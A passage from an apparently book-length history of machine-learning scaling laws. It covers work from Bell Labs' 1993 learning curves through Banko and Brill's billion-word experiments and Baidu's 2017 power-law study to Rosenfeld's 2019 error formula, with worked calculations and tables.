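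The usual exponents of 0.5 and 1 thus came from a machine with a fixed number of parameters learning from an unchanging source of examples. Novikov's model shows how a different assumption about the examples produces much shallower curves. In the model's simplest form, a learner masters each situation the first time it meets it. Suppose that the k-th most common situation occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+α). After D examples, the learner has probably met the situations that occur more often than once in D, and has missed most of the rarer ones. The error is the rarer situations' combined share of all cases, which shrinks as D^(−α/(1+α)). The exponent is 0.5 if α is 1, but only about 0.09 if α is 0.1, because rare situations then make up much more of the total.

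Language and images contain many rare cases, so this is a plausible reason why real exponents were smaller than the theorists of 1992 expected, though probably not the whole reason. Novikov acknowledges that the model leaves out generalisation. In the model, mastering one situation teaches the learner nothing about any other, and neural networks would be of little use if they worked like that.

### Three weeks of training at Bell Labs

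Experimenters soon put learning curves to practical use. A group at AT&T Bell Laboratories wanted to train a new network on a database of 60,000 handwritten digits. The full training would take three weeks, and they wanted to know beforehand whether the result would be good enough to justify the time. In *Learning Curves*, Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993) explained how they predicted the result from smaller runs.

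Cortes and colleagues warned that picking the best candidate network after training each on a small sample could mislead, because the ranking might change with more data. They drew an example in which the best network at 10,000 examples is the wrong choice for a database of more than 15,000. They therefore needed the whole learning curve, which is hard to fit because nobody knows the irreducible error in advance.

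Their solution was to use the training error as well, meaning the error on the examples that the network has trained on. It starts low, because a network can nearly memorise a small set, and rises as the set grows. The error on new examples starts high and falls. The group assumed that both approach the irreducible error c at the same rate, from opposite sides:

test error = c + a × D^(−b)

training error = c − a × D^(−b)

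The test and training errors add up to 2c, whatever the amount of data. Subtracting the training error from the test error removes c and leaves 2a × D^(−b), a pure power law, which is a straight line on a log-log plot. Suppose a network trained on 1,000 examples gets 9% of new examples and 1% of its training examples wrong, and with 4,000 examples it gets 7% and 3% wrong. The sum is 10% both times, so the irreducible error, c, is 5%. The difference falls from 8 points to 4 with four times the data, so the exponent, b, is 0.5. With 16,000 examples the difference should be 2 points, which puts the test error at 6%.

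Cortes and colleagues first tried the method on a simple classifier that separated the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. They fitted the lines to runs with up to 2,560 examples, extended them to about 15,000, and found an excellent match. A small network with several layers also followed the straight lines. They then applied the method to a real decision, between LeNet, a network for reading digits, and a modified version with more feature maps, which are banks of detectors for small visual patterns. After 12,000 digits it was obvious that the new version would win, but they wanted to know by how much. From three measured points they predicted that, with all 60,000 digits, its error would be less than half of LeNet's. When they ran the full training, the result was close to the prediction, though they showed this only on a graph and gave no figure for the difference.

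This was a specific forecast of how a larger training run would turn out, and it succeeded for the reason given. It was also modest, covering about a fivefold increase in data on a single task. The group measured exponents between 0.5 and 1, as the theory had predicted. They noticed that harder tasks, with more irreducible error, had lower exponents, which no existing theory explained.

Steep curves like these may have made scale look less promising than it was. With an exponent of 1, ten times the data removes 90% of the reducible error, so a network soon gets close to the lowest error it can reach, and after that only a better design can help. Cortes and colleagues therefore used their curves to choose between designs.

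### A billion words

In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill, two researchers at Microsoft, wanted to build a better grammar checker. Improving the learning algorithms or finding richer ways to describe the text to them would have been expensive, so they first decided to see what would happen if they trained existing methods on much more text.

In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Banko and Brill (2001) chose the task of picking the right word from a set that writers often confuse, such as "then" and "than", or "weather" and "whether". They replaced each of these words with a marker, and the learner had to predict the missing word from its context. Well-edited text already contains the right answer, so nobody had to label the examples by hand. Language models get their training examples from ordinary text in much the same way.

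Earlier systems for this task had learned from a million words or less. Banko and Brill collected a billion, from news articles, scientific abstracts, government transcripts, literature and other prose. They trained several learning algorithms on larger and larger portions of this text. They then tested them on a million words of the *Wall Street Journal*, which they had excluded from the training text, and averaged the results over ten sets of words.

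Banko and Brill's companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, began with the kind of learning curve their colleagues were used to. It stopped at a million words, had a linear axis, and seemed to be flattening, so a reader might have expected only minor gains from more text. They then extended the curve to a billion words on a logarithmic axis, and accuracy kept rising in roughly a straight line. The worst learner with about 20 million words did better than the best learner with one million.

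The ranking of the learners also changed as the training data grew. One very simple learner counted which of the confusable words had appeared most often between the same two neighbouring words. It was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion, while the learner that had been worst at a million improved a great deal. Cortes and colleagues had warned of such crossings eight years earlier. If they were common, many published comparisons between language-processing methods were little help in judging which method was better, because they had typically used less than a million words.

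Banko and Brill called their curves "log-linear", meaning that each tenfold increase in text raised accuracy by about the same number of points. Hestness and colleagues later read the same results as an apparent power law in the error. The published results for two pairs of words allow a rough estimate of the exponent. As the text grew from a million words to a billion, the error fell from 3.76% to 1.22% for "then" and "than", which implies an exponent of about 0.16, and from 18.17% to 9.79% for "among" and "between", which implies about 0.09. Two points can't establish the shape of a curve, and this calculation assumes that there is no irreducible error. Both values lie within the range that Baidu reported in 2017, and far below the 0.5 that theorists had expected.

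Banko and Brill also examined a sample of the mistakes that one learner still made after training on the full billion words. In 57% of them, the context contained an informative word that was absent from the training text, so even more text might have helped. This fits the idea that a long tail of rare cases keeps learning curves shallow. In another 42%, the learner looked at too few nearby words to settle the answer. More training would not have reduced this part of the error, but a system that could use the whole sentence or document might have removed some of it.

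The learners' stored models grew with the text. Hestness and colleagues estimated that, for two of the methods, model size rose as the 0.72 power of the amount of data, so ten times the text needed a model about five times as large. Banko and Brill treated this mainly as a storage problem and suggested compressing the models.

They advised the field to put more effort into larger annotated collections and less into comparing methods on small ones. Few tasks come with free labels, so they estimated what the labels would cost. Having people check the part of speech of every word in a billion-word collection, at an average of 5.5 seconds a word and $10 an hour, would take 1.5 million hours and cost $15 million, which they considered infeasible. If software could pick out exactly the labels that needed correcting, the cost would fall to about $2 million, and if each correction also fixed nine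 similar errors, to about $200,000. They also tried having ten classifiers label new text automatically, keeping only the labels on which all ten agreed. Accuracy rose at first but then fell, probably because the cases on which the classifiers all agreed were not typical.

Researchers at Google found much the same in machine translation. In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007) trained models on up to 2 trillion tokens (words and punctuation marks), and the models stored up to 300 billion short word sequences. They introduced a crude method, which they named Stupid Backoff, for estimating the probability of sequences that a model had never seen. As the amount of text grew, its results came close to those of a more sophisticated method.

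In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira, also at Google, turned this experience into general advice. They urged researchers to stop aiming for "extremely elegant theories" and to make use of data, "the best ally we have". They argued that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less. Banko and Brill's results support this only in part. Their simplest learner, given 10 million words, beat all the others trained on one million, but it came last when all were trained on a billion. Every learner improved with more data, but some improved much more than others.

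### Speech, and a talk in Montreal

By the mid-2010s, deep neural networks were replacing older methods in speech and image recognition. One of the early learning curves for deep networks came from Deep Speech 2, a speech recognition system that Baidu published in 2015. According to Hestness and colleagues, its developers trained a model with 68 million parameters on varying amounts of recorded speech, and the share of words it got wrong fell as a power law in the amount of data. Because they kept the model's size fixed, the experiment could not show how much a larger network would add.

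Dario Amodei, one of the developers, recalled in interviews many years later that the networks also improved whenever he made them larger. His account is compatible with the published experiment, which is good evidence that the team had seen a regular gain from data by 2015. The evidence for the gain from larger networks, and for how general he thought the pattern was, is mostly his memory, and he was recalling it as the head of a company that had bet on scale.

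Ilya Sutskever made a much bolder claim in December 2014, when he was at Google and a year before he co-founded OpenAI. In a talk on translation with neural networks at the NIPS machine learning conference in Montreal, he argued that a very large network trained on a large enough dataset was bound to succeed. He was early to believe in scale, but he gave his audience no way to calculate how much a tenfold increase in data or parameters would help.

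### Logarithm or power law

In mid-2017, Chen Sun and colleagues at Google trained image-recognition networks on up to 300 million images from an internal collection. Performance was still improving at 300 million images, and they concluded that it "increases logarithmically based on volume of training data size". Hestness and colleagues, who quote this conclusion, found it curious, and Viering and Loog saw little reason to believe it.

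Under a logarithmic law, each tenfold increase in data removes the same number of percentage points of error. Under a power law, it removes the same proportion of the error that remains. If the exponent is small, it takes a very wide range of data to tell the two apart. Suppose that a network has an error of 60% after 10 million images and follows a power law with an exponent of 0.07 and no irreducible error. A logarithmic curve that matches it at both 10 million and 300 million images stays within 0.4 points of it all the way between them:

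| Images | Error under the power law | Error under the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 30 million | 55.6% | 55.9% |
| 100 million | 51.1% | 51.4% |
| 300 million | 47.3% | 47.3% |
| 3 billion | 40.2% | 38.7% |
| 93 trillion | 19.5% | 0% |

The power-law and logarithmic curves are so close because multiplying the data by r multiplies the error by r^(−b), which equals e^(−b × ln r). When b × ln r is small, this is approximately 1 − b × ln r, a straight line in the logarithm of the data. With thirty times the data and an exponent b of 0.07, b × ln r is about 0.24, so the exact multiplier is 0.79 and the approximation gives 0.76. With an exponent of 0.5, the approximation would give a negative error over the same range, so the two laws would be easy to tell apart.

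The curves must eventually separate. Viering and Loog point out that measures such as accuracy have a maximum, so a logarithmic law must break down at some point. In the example, the logarithmic curve reaches zero error at 93 trillion images and would go below zero after that. Over the range that Sun and colleagues could test, however, a logarithm may have described their measurements well. The difference matters mainly to someone who wants to extend the curve far beyond that range.

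Experiments with older methods had not settled which formula to use either. Viering and Loog report that Frey and Fisher found a power law fitted best on 12 of 14 datasets for decision trees, which classify examples through a series of simple tests. A larger study of decision trees used 121 datasets, and one of the simple formulas fitted well on 86 of them. Of those 86, an exponential curve, which falls much faster than a power law in the long run, fitted best on 64, and a power law on 13. That study judged the formulas only on points already measured, so it did not test which would predict the next, larger run.

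## Baidu's 2017 study of four kinds of task

By the autumn of 2017, researchers had measured learning curves for handwritten digits, easily confused words, speech and photographs. Each group had used its own method, and they disagreed about which formula fitted the curves. In December, Hestness and eight colleagues at Baidu published curves for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, using much the same method for all four.

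Baidu's researchers started from the practical question of how a company can make a neural network more accurate. It can look for a better design, collect more data or buy more computing power. They wrote that better designs often depend on "unreliable epiphany", whereas a company can decide how much data and computing power to pay for. If error fell predictably with scale, the company could also estimate how much accuracy it would gain for the money. The researchers presented adding data and computing power as a lower-risk complement to the search for better designs.

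### Fifty years of GPU time

The procedure was roughly the same for each task:

1. Choose a network that recent papers had shown to be among the best on a large dataset, and reproduce the published result.
2. Shuffle the dataset and take portions of it, called shards, each about twice as large as the one before: 0.1% of the data, then 0.2%, then 0.4%, and so on. Keep a separate set of examples for measuring error.
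3. Train many versions of the network on the smallest shard, with different numbers and widths of layers, and keep the one with the lowest error on the separate examples.
4. For the next shard, estimate how much larger the best network will be, train several candidates, and again keep the best. For most tasks, also try different training settings, such as how far each step shifts the parameters.
5. Plot the lowest error for each shard against the shard's size on logarithmic axes, and measure the slope.

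The study took roughly 50 years of computing time on GPUs, the graphics chips that most researchers use to train networks. That is equivalent to 600 chips running for a month. The longest single run took six weeks. The study needed so much computing time partly because each point on a curve required a search through many networks. That search was probably necessary, because Lourie and colleagues later found, with small language models, that someone who tries only a few combinations of settings can miss a scaling law.

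The Baidu team also used the curve to spot mistakes in training. Their word models began to drift above the straight line at 10% of the dataset, and their character models at 2%. They took this as a sign of poor training settings and searched harder for better ones. Larger steps and more examples per step usually closed much of the gap, and the retuned word models settled at or just above the line.

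This approach can bias the fit, because a team that searches harder only when a point misses the line will end up with points closer to the line than they would otherwise be. The line is still real, since searching cannot produce a lower error than a network can reach, but the fit may look a little closer than it should. Cortes and colleagues at Bell Labs ran a stricter test in 1993, when they predicted the result of a full training run before carrying it out.

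### The exponents

| Task | Measure of error | Exponent | Cut from ten times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, German to English | Share of words or word pieces wrong | 0.128 | 26% | about 225 times as much |
| Predicting the next word | Loss | 0.0656 | 14% | about 39,000 times as much |
| Predicting the next character | Loss | about 0.094 | 19% | about 1,600 times as much |
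| Naming the object in a photograph | Share of first guesses wrong | 0.309 | 51% | about 9 times as much |
| Speech recognition | Share of characters wrong | 0.299 | 50% | about 10 times as much |

The last two columns are calculated from the exponents, assuming no irreducible error. All the exponents are well below the 0.5 or 1 that theorists had expected. In an appendix, Hestness and colleagues proved that a model which learns the odds of a coin by counting flips has an exponent of 0.5, but they could not explain why real tasks were so much slower to learn. They suspected that the structure of each task was the reason.

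One reason for this suspicion was that different networks for the same task had nearly the same exponent. For speech, they tested Deep Speech 2 and a network with quite a different internal structure, and measured exponents of 0.299 and 0.296. For predicting words, they tested LSTMs with two and four layers and a highway network. Both designs are types of recurrent network, which reads text one item at a time. Going from two layers to four made the LSTM about 1.5% less accurate but did not change the exponent. The paper's text gives the same exponent, to within 1%, for all three word models, though a table in the appendix lists 0.070 for the highway network.

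These measurements also help test whether learning curves follow a power law or a logarithm. The word models are weak evidence because their loss fell by only a third as the shards grew 400-fold, from 0.1% to 40% of a dataset of about a billion words. A logarithmic curve that matched the power law at both ends would stay within 2% of it in between. The photographs are a better test because the error fell by about two-thirds, even though the useful range ran only from about 25 to 800 pictures of each object. A logarithmic curve matched at both ends of that range would be as much as 15% above the power law in between.

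The exponent also depends on how errors are measured. For the same image networks, it is 0.309 when a network gets one guess per picture, 0.488 when it gets five guesses and a picture counts as wrong only if all five miss, and 0.350 when measured by loss. Comparisons between tasks therefore need some care, because the table reports loss for language models but the share of pictures misclassified for image networks.

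### One network, or the best network for each shard

In their first translation experiments, Hestness and colleagues kept network size fixed, as the theory assumes. The error followed a power law plus a constant, with an exponent of 0.360 for a network with 17 million parameters and 0.300 for one with 48 million. But the curve through the best network for each shard had an exponent of only 0.128. This looks odd, since choosing the best network for each shard should work at least as well as using the same one throughout.

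The exponents differ because they describe different quantities. Some error remains once a fixed network has no capacity left to learn more. The fixed network's exponent applies only to the error above that floor, while the exponent of the best-network curve applies to the whole error.

Suppose a small network gets 50% of words wrong on the first shard, and its error can't fall below 32.5%. With an exponent of 0.36, ten times the data brings its error down to 40%, a hundred times to 36%, and a thousand times to 34%. If a team moves to a larger network each time, and the exponent is 0.128, the same increases in data bring the error down to 37%, 28% and 21%.

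The speech experiments showed that a network's size limits how much data it can benefit from. A version of Deep Speech 2 with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of recorded speech, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. A version with 87 million parameters stayed close to the curve for the best network at each amount of data for much longer. Someone who added data without enlarging the network would have seen the curve flatten, and could easily have concluded that more data no longer helped.

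The best model size grew more slowly than the dataset. For the two-layer LSTM and the highway network, it grew roughly as the number of words to the power of 0.69, so ten times the text needed about five times the parameters. The exponent was 0.78 for the four-layer LSTM, which used its extra parameters less efficiently. For photographs it was 0.573, so ten times the images needed fewer than four times the parameters. Even the smallest subsets of the image data needed a network with at least 3.4 million parameters.

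The team trained the character models with two procedures for adjusting parameters, plain stochastic gradient descent and the newer Adam. Adam lowered the loss by about 5%, but the best networks trained with it needed 8 to 11 times as many parameters. The slope of the error curve hardly changed, at 0.0936 with gradient descent and 0.0954 with Adam.

### From guessing to the irreducible error

Hestness and colleagues divided a learning curve into three regions. In the small-data region, a network does no better than guessing. With fewer than about 25 pictures of each of 1,000 objects, the image networks were wrong about 99.9% of the time, the same as if they had picked an object at random. In the power-law region, each new training example improves the network's performance on examples it has not seen. In the region of irreducible error, neither more data nor a larger network helps.

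The team reached this last region only with toy problems. For real tasks, they suggested using human performance as a guide. If people do better than the network with the same information, the network can probably still improve.

It is hard to estimate where a loss curve will flatten before it has done so. English is partly unpredictable, so no model can bring its loss to zero, but the fitted curves for language have no constant term to represent this minimum and would eventually fall below any limit above zero. In a 2019 follow-up, *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos published the full formula for the word models and set a target of 2.48 nats per word, close to the estimated limit for English (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

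If the limit is exactly 2.48, a curve that levels off there can match the published power law at both ends of the measured range and stay within 3% of it in between. But at a hundred times the largest shard, or about 31 billion words, the power law gives a loss of 2.64 and the levelling curve gives 3.01. At ten thousand times the largest shard, the power law gives 1.95, which is below the assumed limit.

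The curve that levels off has an exponent of about 0.16 for the part of the loss that a model can remove, more than twice the published 0.0656. Language models may therefore seem to improve slowly partly because English is unpredictable, rather than because of how fast networks learn what is predictable.

### What ten times the data would buy

A team working on translation, for example, could plan with such a curve. Multiplying the data by ten multiplies the error by 10^(−0.128), or 0.745, a cut of about a quarter. In 2019, Hestness and colleagues put the error of the best system of this kind at 28%, with a training set of 130 million word pieces. On the fitted curve, 1.3 billion word pieces would lower that to 21%, and 13 billion to about 15.5%.

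The calculation assumes that the new text resembles the old, that the team finds a suitably larger network each time, and that irreducible error stays negligible. The exponent was also partly a projection. In the largest translation runs, the error drifted above the straight line, and the Baidu team described 0.128 as roughly what one would get by projecting the curve forward. They blamed the drift on networks running out of capacity and becoming harder to train, and thought a more exhaustive search would bring the results closer to the line.

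The Baidu researchers expected language to need far more data than other tasks because language models improve more slowly as data grows. A tenfold increase in recorded speech would halve a speech recogniser's error, while a tenfold increase in text would lower a word-level language model's loss by only a seventh. They wrote that the gains would be "immense" if someone found a way to steepen the curve for language towards the exponent of 0.5 that theory predicts.

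### Advice to researchers and chip designers

The paper's boldest claim is that better model designs shift the learning curve down without making it steeper. Hestness and colleagues wrote that they had yet to find anything that changed the power law's exponent. They argued that beating the power law would require a network to learn more from each additional example as the dataset grew, which might be hard without changing the data. They suggested that others try filtering the data, generating extra examples from it, or training networks to learn from only a few examples.

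The evidence for this claim was limited, because the Baidu researchers compared clearly different designs for only two of the four kinds of task, word prediction and speech. All the image networks belonged to one family, ResNets, and all the translation networks were LSTMs. For translation, the researchers did find a similar exponent with and without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

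A design that only shifts the curve can still be worth a lot of extra data, and the flatter the curve, the more data it is worth. On the fitted curve for word models, lowering the loss by 10% takes about five times as much text, so a design that did the same would be worth a fivefold increase in data. For photographs, a design that cut the error by 10% would be worth only 1.4 times as many pictures. The study supports the view that returns from scale are more predictable than returns from new ideas, but it doesn't show that they are larger.

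If all designs for a task share an exponent, their curves are parallel on logarithmic axes and never cross. The Baidu team concluded that researchers should be able to compare designs on small datasets and train only the best one on a large dataset. This seems to contradict Cortes and colleagues, who had warned that rankings could change with more data, and Banko and Brill, who had observed such changes. But curves for networks of fixed size do cross, because a small network does well with little data and then runs out of capacity. Comparing designs on small datasets is safer if each design's network grows with the data.

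The dataset must also be large enough to reach the power-law region, and the paper gives no rule for telling when it is. The team had seen badly configured networks do no better than guessing on datasets that other networks learned well from. A researcher could easily reject a good design because its settings were poorly chosen.

The Baidu researchers' remaining advice was about computing. Some training runs would take months or years on existing machines, but a team could now estimate how much computing a given accuracy would require before starting. In the researchers' own experiments, the largest networks most often failed because they did not fit in GPU memory. They told chip designers that each faster generation of hardware should bring a predictable gain in accuracy. They also thought that some techniques that make networks faster but less accurate, such as arithmetic with fewer digits,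 might be worthwhile, because a team could use the time saved to train a larger network on more data and recover the lost accuracy. When Baidu Research announced the paper, it hoped the findings would start a broader conversation about how to speed up progress in deep learning.

### What the study left out

The Baidu paper has no formula that predicts error from training compute, but a reader can derive a rough one from its other results. If a team makes the same number of passes through the data at every scale, compute grows with the product of parameters and data. Lowering a word model's loss by 10% takes about five times the text and three times the parameters, and so about fifteen times the compute. Under that assumption, loss is roughly proportional to compute to the power of −0.039.

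However, a team with plenty of text and a fixed amount of computing can't use this derived formula to decide whether to train a larger network or to train a smaller one on more text. Hestness and colleagues chose the network for each point on the Baidu curves by looking for the best one for a given amount of data, regardless of how much computing it took to train.

Soon afterwards, team members Ardalani, Hestness and Diamos studied how a network's size affects both its training time and its accuracy in *Have a Larger Cake and Eat it Faster Too*. Hestness gave a conference talk on the subject in 2018. According to the summary published by O'Reilly, larger networks reach the same accuracy in fewer steps, so training time stays roughly constant as they grow. This suggests that a large network can be a good use of a limited budget, but it doesn't provide a law relating loss to compute.

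The 2017 study also included no transformers, the design that Google researchers had introduced in June 2017 and that nearly all later language models use. Baidu's language, translation and speech networks were all recurrent, so the claim that design does not affect the exponent was not tested on transformers.

The Baidu team did not forecast any new abilities. They measured each network only on the task they had trained it on, and gave no dates for their projections. They described language models as important components of speech recognition and translation systems, but nothing in the paper suggests that a large enough language model might answer questions or write programs.

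### Who found scaling laws first

Around the turn of 2025, people in AI again argued over whether Baidu had discovered scaling laws before OpenAI. Sensi Tech Hub's *Did China's Baidu discover scaling laws before OpenAI?* cited Dario Amodei's recollections of his speech recognition work at Baidu. He made no precise measurements there, so his recollections are evidence only of an early hunch.

The advantages of the approach were not obvious inside Baidu either. According to 成 (2026), in *Anthropic创始人，到底在“百度”经历了什么？*, the Silicon Valley group that included Amodei narrowly lost an internal speech recognition test to engineers from Baidu's search business.

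Andrew Ng, who led the Baidu laboratory, wrote that his team had shown performance improving in a straight line on logarithmic axes. In *focus on the future learn from the past*, he called this "a precursor to OpenAI's scaling laws". MWC Barcelona's speaker biography *Greg Diamos* goes much further. It credits Diamos, one of the study's nine authors, with discovering scaling laws at Baidu and writing the first paper on them, two years before OpenAI.

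The Baidu paper reported a power law for neural networks about two years before OpenAI's did, but the Bell Labs group had already fitted one in 1993. Hestness and colleagues cited Amari's 1992 theory and Banko and Brill's 2001 experiment but not the Bell Labs paper, perhaps because they did not know of it.

How much credit OpenAI deserves depends on what one counts as a scaling law. Weng's *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (2026) treats how to divide compute between model size and data as the core of the subject. By that standard, the Baidu study was incomplete, and OpenAI's 2020 paper supplied the missing part, though later work overturned the split it recommended. 机器之心's *刚刚，翁荔博客上新* (2026), a Chinese version of Weng's post, places both Amari and Baidu in an early period and credits OpenAI with popularising the idea among people who work on language models. The LessWrong post *scaling laws literature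 review* says the modern study of scaling laws "arguably started with" the Baidu paper.

Hestness and colleagues were themselves more careful, writing that, to the best of their knowledge, they were the first to measure how both error and model size change with the amount of data across a broad range of tasks and networks. The Bell Labs experiments covered only handwritten digits, and Banko and Brill's covered only confusable words, so neither contradicts their claim.

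## The formula and the projections of 2019

Baidu's 2017 method required training many candidate networks at full scale, which is the computation a prediction should save. In *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019) looked for a formula that gives the error for any combination of network size and amount of data. The same year, three of the Baidu researchers used the 2017 curves to estimate how much data and computation would be needed to exceed human-level accuracy.

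### One network, widened and narrowed

The four researchers who developed the formula, three of them at MIT, started from two practical questions: for a given task and design, how much data and how big a network does a team need to reach a certain accuracy? To avoid searching for the best network, they decided in advance to widen or narrow every layer by the same factor and leave the training settings unchanged, so that size alone determined the network.

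The study used six image datasets and three text datasets. The largest image dataset was ImageNet, with 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. The other five each had between about 5,600 and 60,000 pictures, of everyday objects, textures, aircraft and human actions. The text datasets had 0.9 million, 2 million and 100 million words. The model trained on the largest of these was Transformer-XL, so the study included a transformer, unlike Baidu's.

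On ImageNet, they combined seven amounts of data, each half the one before, with seven sizes of network, each a quarter of the one before. The largest network was the standard ResNet-50, with 25.5 million parameters, and the smallest had about 6,000. When they held the data fixed and enlarged the network, the error fell roughly along a power law and then levelled off at a value that depended on the amount of data. The same happened when they held the network fixed and added data.

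Rosenfeld and colleagues then listed what an acceptable formula would have to do:

1. With almost no data, or almost no parameters, the error equals that of random guessing.
2. With the data fixed, the error falls as a power law as the network grows, then levels off.
3. With the network fixed, the error falls as a power law as the data grows, then levels off.
4. Some error remains however large both become.
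5. The error changes smoothly and never rises as either one grows.

The fifth rule does not always hold for real networks. On the pictures of human actions, the error rose again slightly for the largest networks because they had started to overfit the training examples.

### The formula, term by term

The formula has two steps. The first adds up three sources of error:

s = D^(−α) + b × N^(−β) + c

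Here D is the amount of data and N is the number of parameters. The first term shrinks as the data grows and the second as the network grows, while c stays the same. The constant b sets how much the network's size matters relative to the data. If the network grows without limit, the second term vanishes and the error settles at D^(−α) + c for a given amount of data. The terms are added together because a sum satisfies both the second and third rules.

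The second step turns s into an error rate and takes care of random guessing:

error = g × s / √(s² + η²)

The error rate of random guessing is g, which is 99.9% for 1,000 equally common categories. The constant η determines where guessing gives way to learning. If s is much larger than η, the fraction is close to 1 and the network is guessing. If s is much smaller, the error is roughly g × s/η, so it follows the three-term sum. (The paper writes this step with a complex number, but the result is the same.)

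For ImageNet, the fitted values were α = 0.75, β = 0.61, b = 0.76, c = 3.63 and η = 18.5. The paper doesn't give the units of D and N, but the values produce sensible errors only if both are fractions, of the full dataset and of the standard ResNet-50. With the full dataset and the standard network, s is 1 + 0.76 + 3.63, or 5.39. The error is then 99.9% × 5.39/√(5.39² + 18.5²), which is 28%. The same calculation for other combinations gives:

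| Share of the images | Share of the parameters | Data term | Size term | s | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/64 | 1/4,096 | 22.6 | 121 | 148 | 99% |
| 1/8 | 1/16 | 4.76 | 4.12 | 12.5 | 56% |
| 1/8 | All | 4.76 | 0.76 | 9.15 | 44% |
| All | 1/16 | 1 | 4.12 | 8.75 | 43% |
| All | All | 1 | 0.76 | 5.39 | 28% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 3.63 | 19% |

In the second row, enlarging only the network would bring the error down to 44%, and adding only data would bring it down to 43%. Doing both brings it down to 28%. The exponents are much larger than the 0.309 that Baidu measured for photographs, mainly because they apply only to the part of the error above a floor.

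Rosenfeld and colleagues did not claim to have found the true law. They thought the three-term sum was well motivated, but called their treatment of the transition from guessing "solely a convenience". The *scaling laws literature review* later recommended other formulas for the transitions at both ends of the curve.

### Predicting large runs from small ones

To test the fit, the group repeatedly set aside a tenth of the measured points, fitted the formula to the rest, and used it to predict the points left out. Across the datasets, the predictions were off by less than 1% of the true error on average, with a standard deviation below 5%. The standard deviation is more informative because overestimates and underestimates cancel out in the average. At an error of 28%, it is about 1.4 percentage points. The formula had five or six adjustable numbers to fit 42 to 49 points, too few to match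 every point regardless of the pattern. It did nearly as well on one image collection when the group tried three designs and two training procedures, and it also worked when they made networks deeper instead of wider.

In a harder test, extrapolation, they fitted the formula only to ImageNet runs that used at most a sixteenth of the largest network's parameters and an eighth of the images. They then predicted the error of every combination in which both the network and the dataset were larger. Going by the sizes they list, they used 20 small runs to predict 6 larger ones, the largest of which took about 128 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit. The predictions were off by 4.5% on average, with a standard deviation of 4.7%. In a similar test on the 100 million words of text, the figures were 0.5% and 1.7%.

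This resembles what the Bell Labs group had done in 1993, but with network size as a second variable. The predictions were poor when the small runs had barely got beyond guessing, as happened with the aircraft, textures and human actions datasets, because those runs contained too little information about the slope. Anyone could recognise this condition before making a prediction. None of the networks had more than about 45 million parameters, so the tests provide little evidence about whether the formula would hold for a network a thousand times larger.

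The fixed training settings were also a weakness. Rosenfeld and colleagues wrote that they had shown their result only for fixed settings, and guessed that the curves would have the same form if a rule adjusted the settings with size.

### What the formula was for

The group mostly had engineering in mind. Engineers could use the formula to compare designs by how their errors would fall with scale, instead of by how small versions ranked, and to work out when a larger network would stop being worthwhile. On the ImageNet values, a network about 28 times the size of ResNet-50, with some 700 million parameters, would bring the size term down to a tenth of the data term, and beyond that only more photographs would reduce the error much.

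The most far-sighted use took up a few lines of the paper's discussion. Rosenfeld and colleagues asked which combination of data and parameters reaches a given error with the least training compute, if the number of passes through the data is fixed. They found that it satisfies

α × D^(−α) = β × b × N^(−β)

At this point, 1% more data lowers s as much as 1% more parameters would. If the network is larger than this, the team would do better to spend some of the compute on data. With the ImageNet values, the best network for the full dataset has 0.45 times the parameters of ResNet-50, or about 12 million. If the budget grows tenfold, the team should make the network about 3.6 times larger and use about 2.8 times as much data.

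*A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* raised the question of how to divide compute between model size and data. It appeared online on 27 September 2019, about four months before the paper from OpenAI, which usually gets the credit for raising the question. Rosenfeld and colleagues had the right question and a method for answering it, but they ran no experiment to check the answer and did not calculate what it implied for language models, where budgets were about to grow fastest.

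In his doctoral thesis, *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning*, Rosenfeld (2021) compared the field to attempts at flight before anyone understood lift. He wrote that OpenAI had followed his group's work with "very similar results" for language models, at a much larger scale. The three-term sum was still in use in 2022, when Hoffmann and colleagues used it for language models, according to *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025).

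### Baidu's targets

On 18 February 2019, seven months before the formula appeared, Hestness and colleagues presented *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* at PPoPP, a conference on parallel programming. They wanted to tell hardware designers what future networks would need.

They chose a target for each of five tasks by asking experts and consulting earlier estimates of the lowest possible error. They then used the 2017 curves to calculate how much data and how large a model each target would require. For predicting words, the best loss at the time was 3.37 nats and the target was 2.48, so the loss had to fall by a factor of 1.36. With an exponent of 0.066, this would take 1.36^(1/0.066), or about 100 times the data. The best model size grew as the 0.68 power of the data, so the model had to be 100^0.68, or about 23 times, larger.

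| Task | Best result then | Target | More data | Larger model | Resulting parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting words (nats per word) | 3.37 | 2.48 | 100 times | 23 times | 23.8 billion |
| Predicting characters (bits per character) | 1.30 | 0.70 | 971 times | 456 times | 146 billion |
| Translation (word pieces wrong) | 28% | 12% | 750 times | 90 times | 18.9 billion |
| Speech recognition (characters wrong) | 9.5% | 4% | 33 times | 6.6 times | 727 million |
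| Naming objects in photographs (first guesses wrong) | 19.4% | 5% | 81 times | 12 times | 732 million |

The speech figure looks like a mistake, because the exponent printed beside it, 0.291, gives about 20 times the data. The character figure shows how sensitive such projections are to the exponent when the curve is this flat. The printed exponent of 0.092 gives about 840 times the data, and getting 971 takes an exponent of 0.090, so a difference of 0.002 changes the projection by more than a tenth.

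The word model would need 77 billion words and the character model 3.4 trillion characters. Hestness and colleagues concluded that models would "easily reach into the 100s of billions of parameters". They cited researchers at Google who already wanted to train a trillion-parameter model on a trillion words but had no curve to predict its accuracy.

This was the clearest quantitative forecast of the period. It named a measurable target and the data and model size needed to reach it, and a later team could check all three. But it was conditional and did not predict when anyone would train such a model. It also did not predict what the model would be able to do. The target of 0.70 bits per character is the figure Branwen gives for people, and by his argument a model would need to know a great deal about the world to reach it. Hestness and colleagues treated it as one more accuracy figure, alongside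 those for speech and photographs.

### Centuries on one chip

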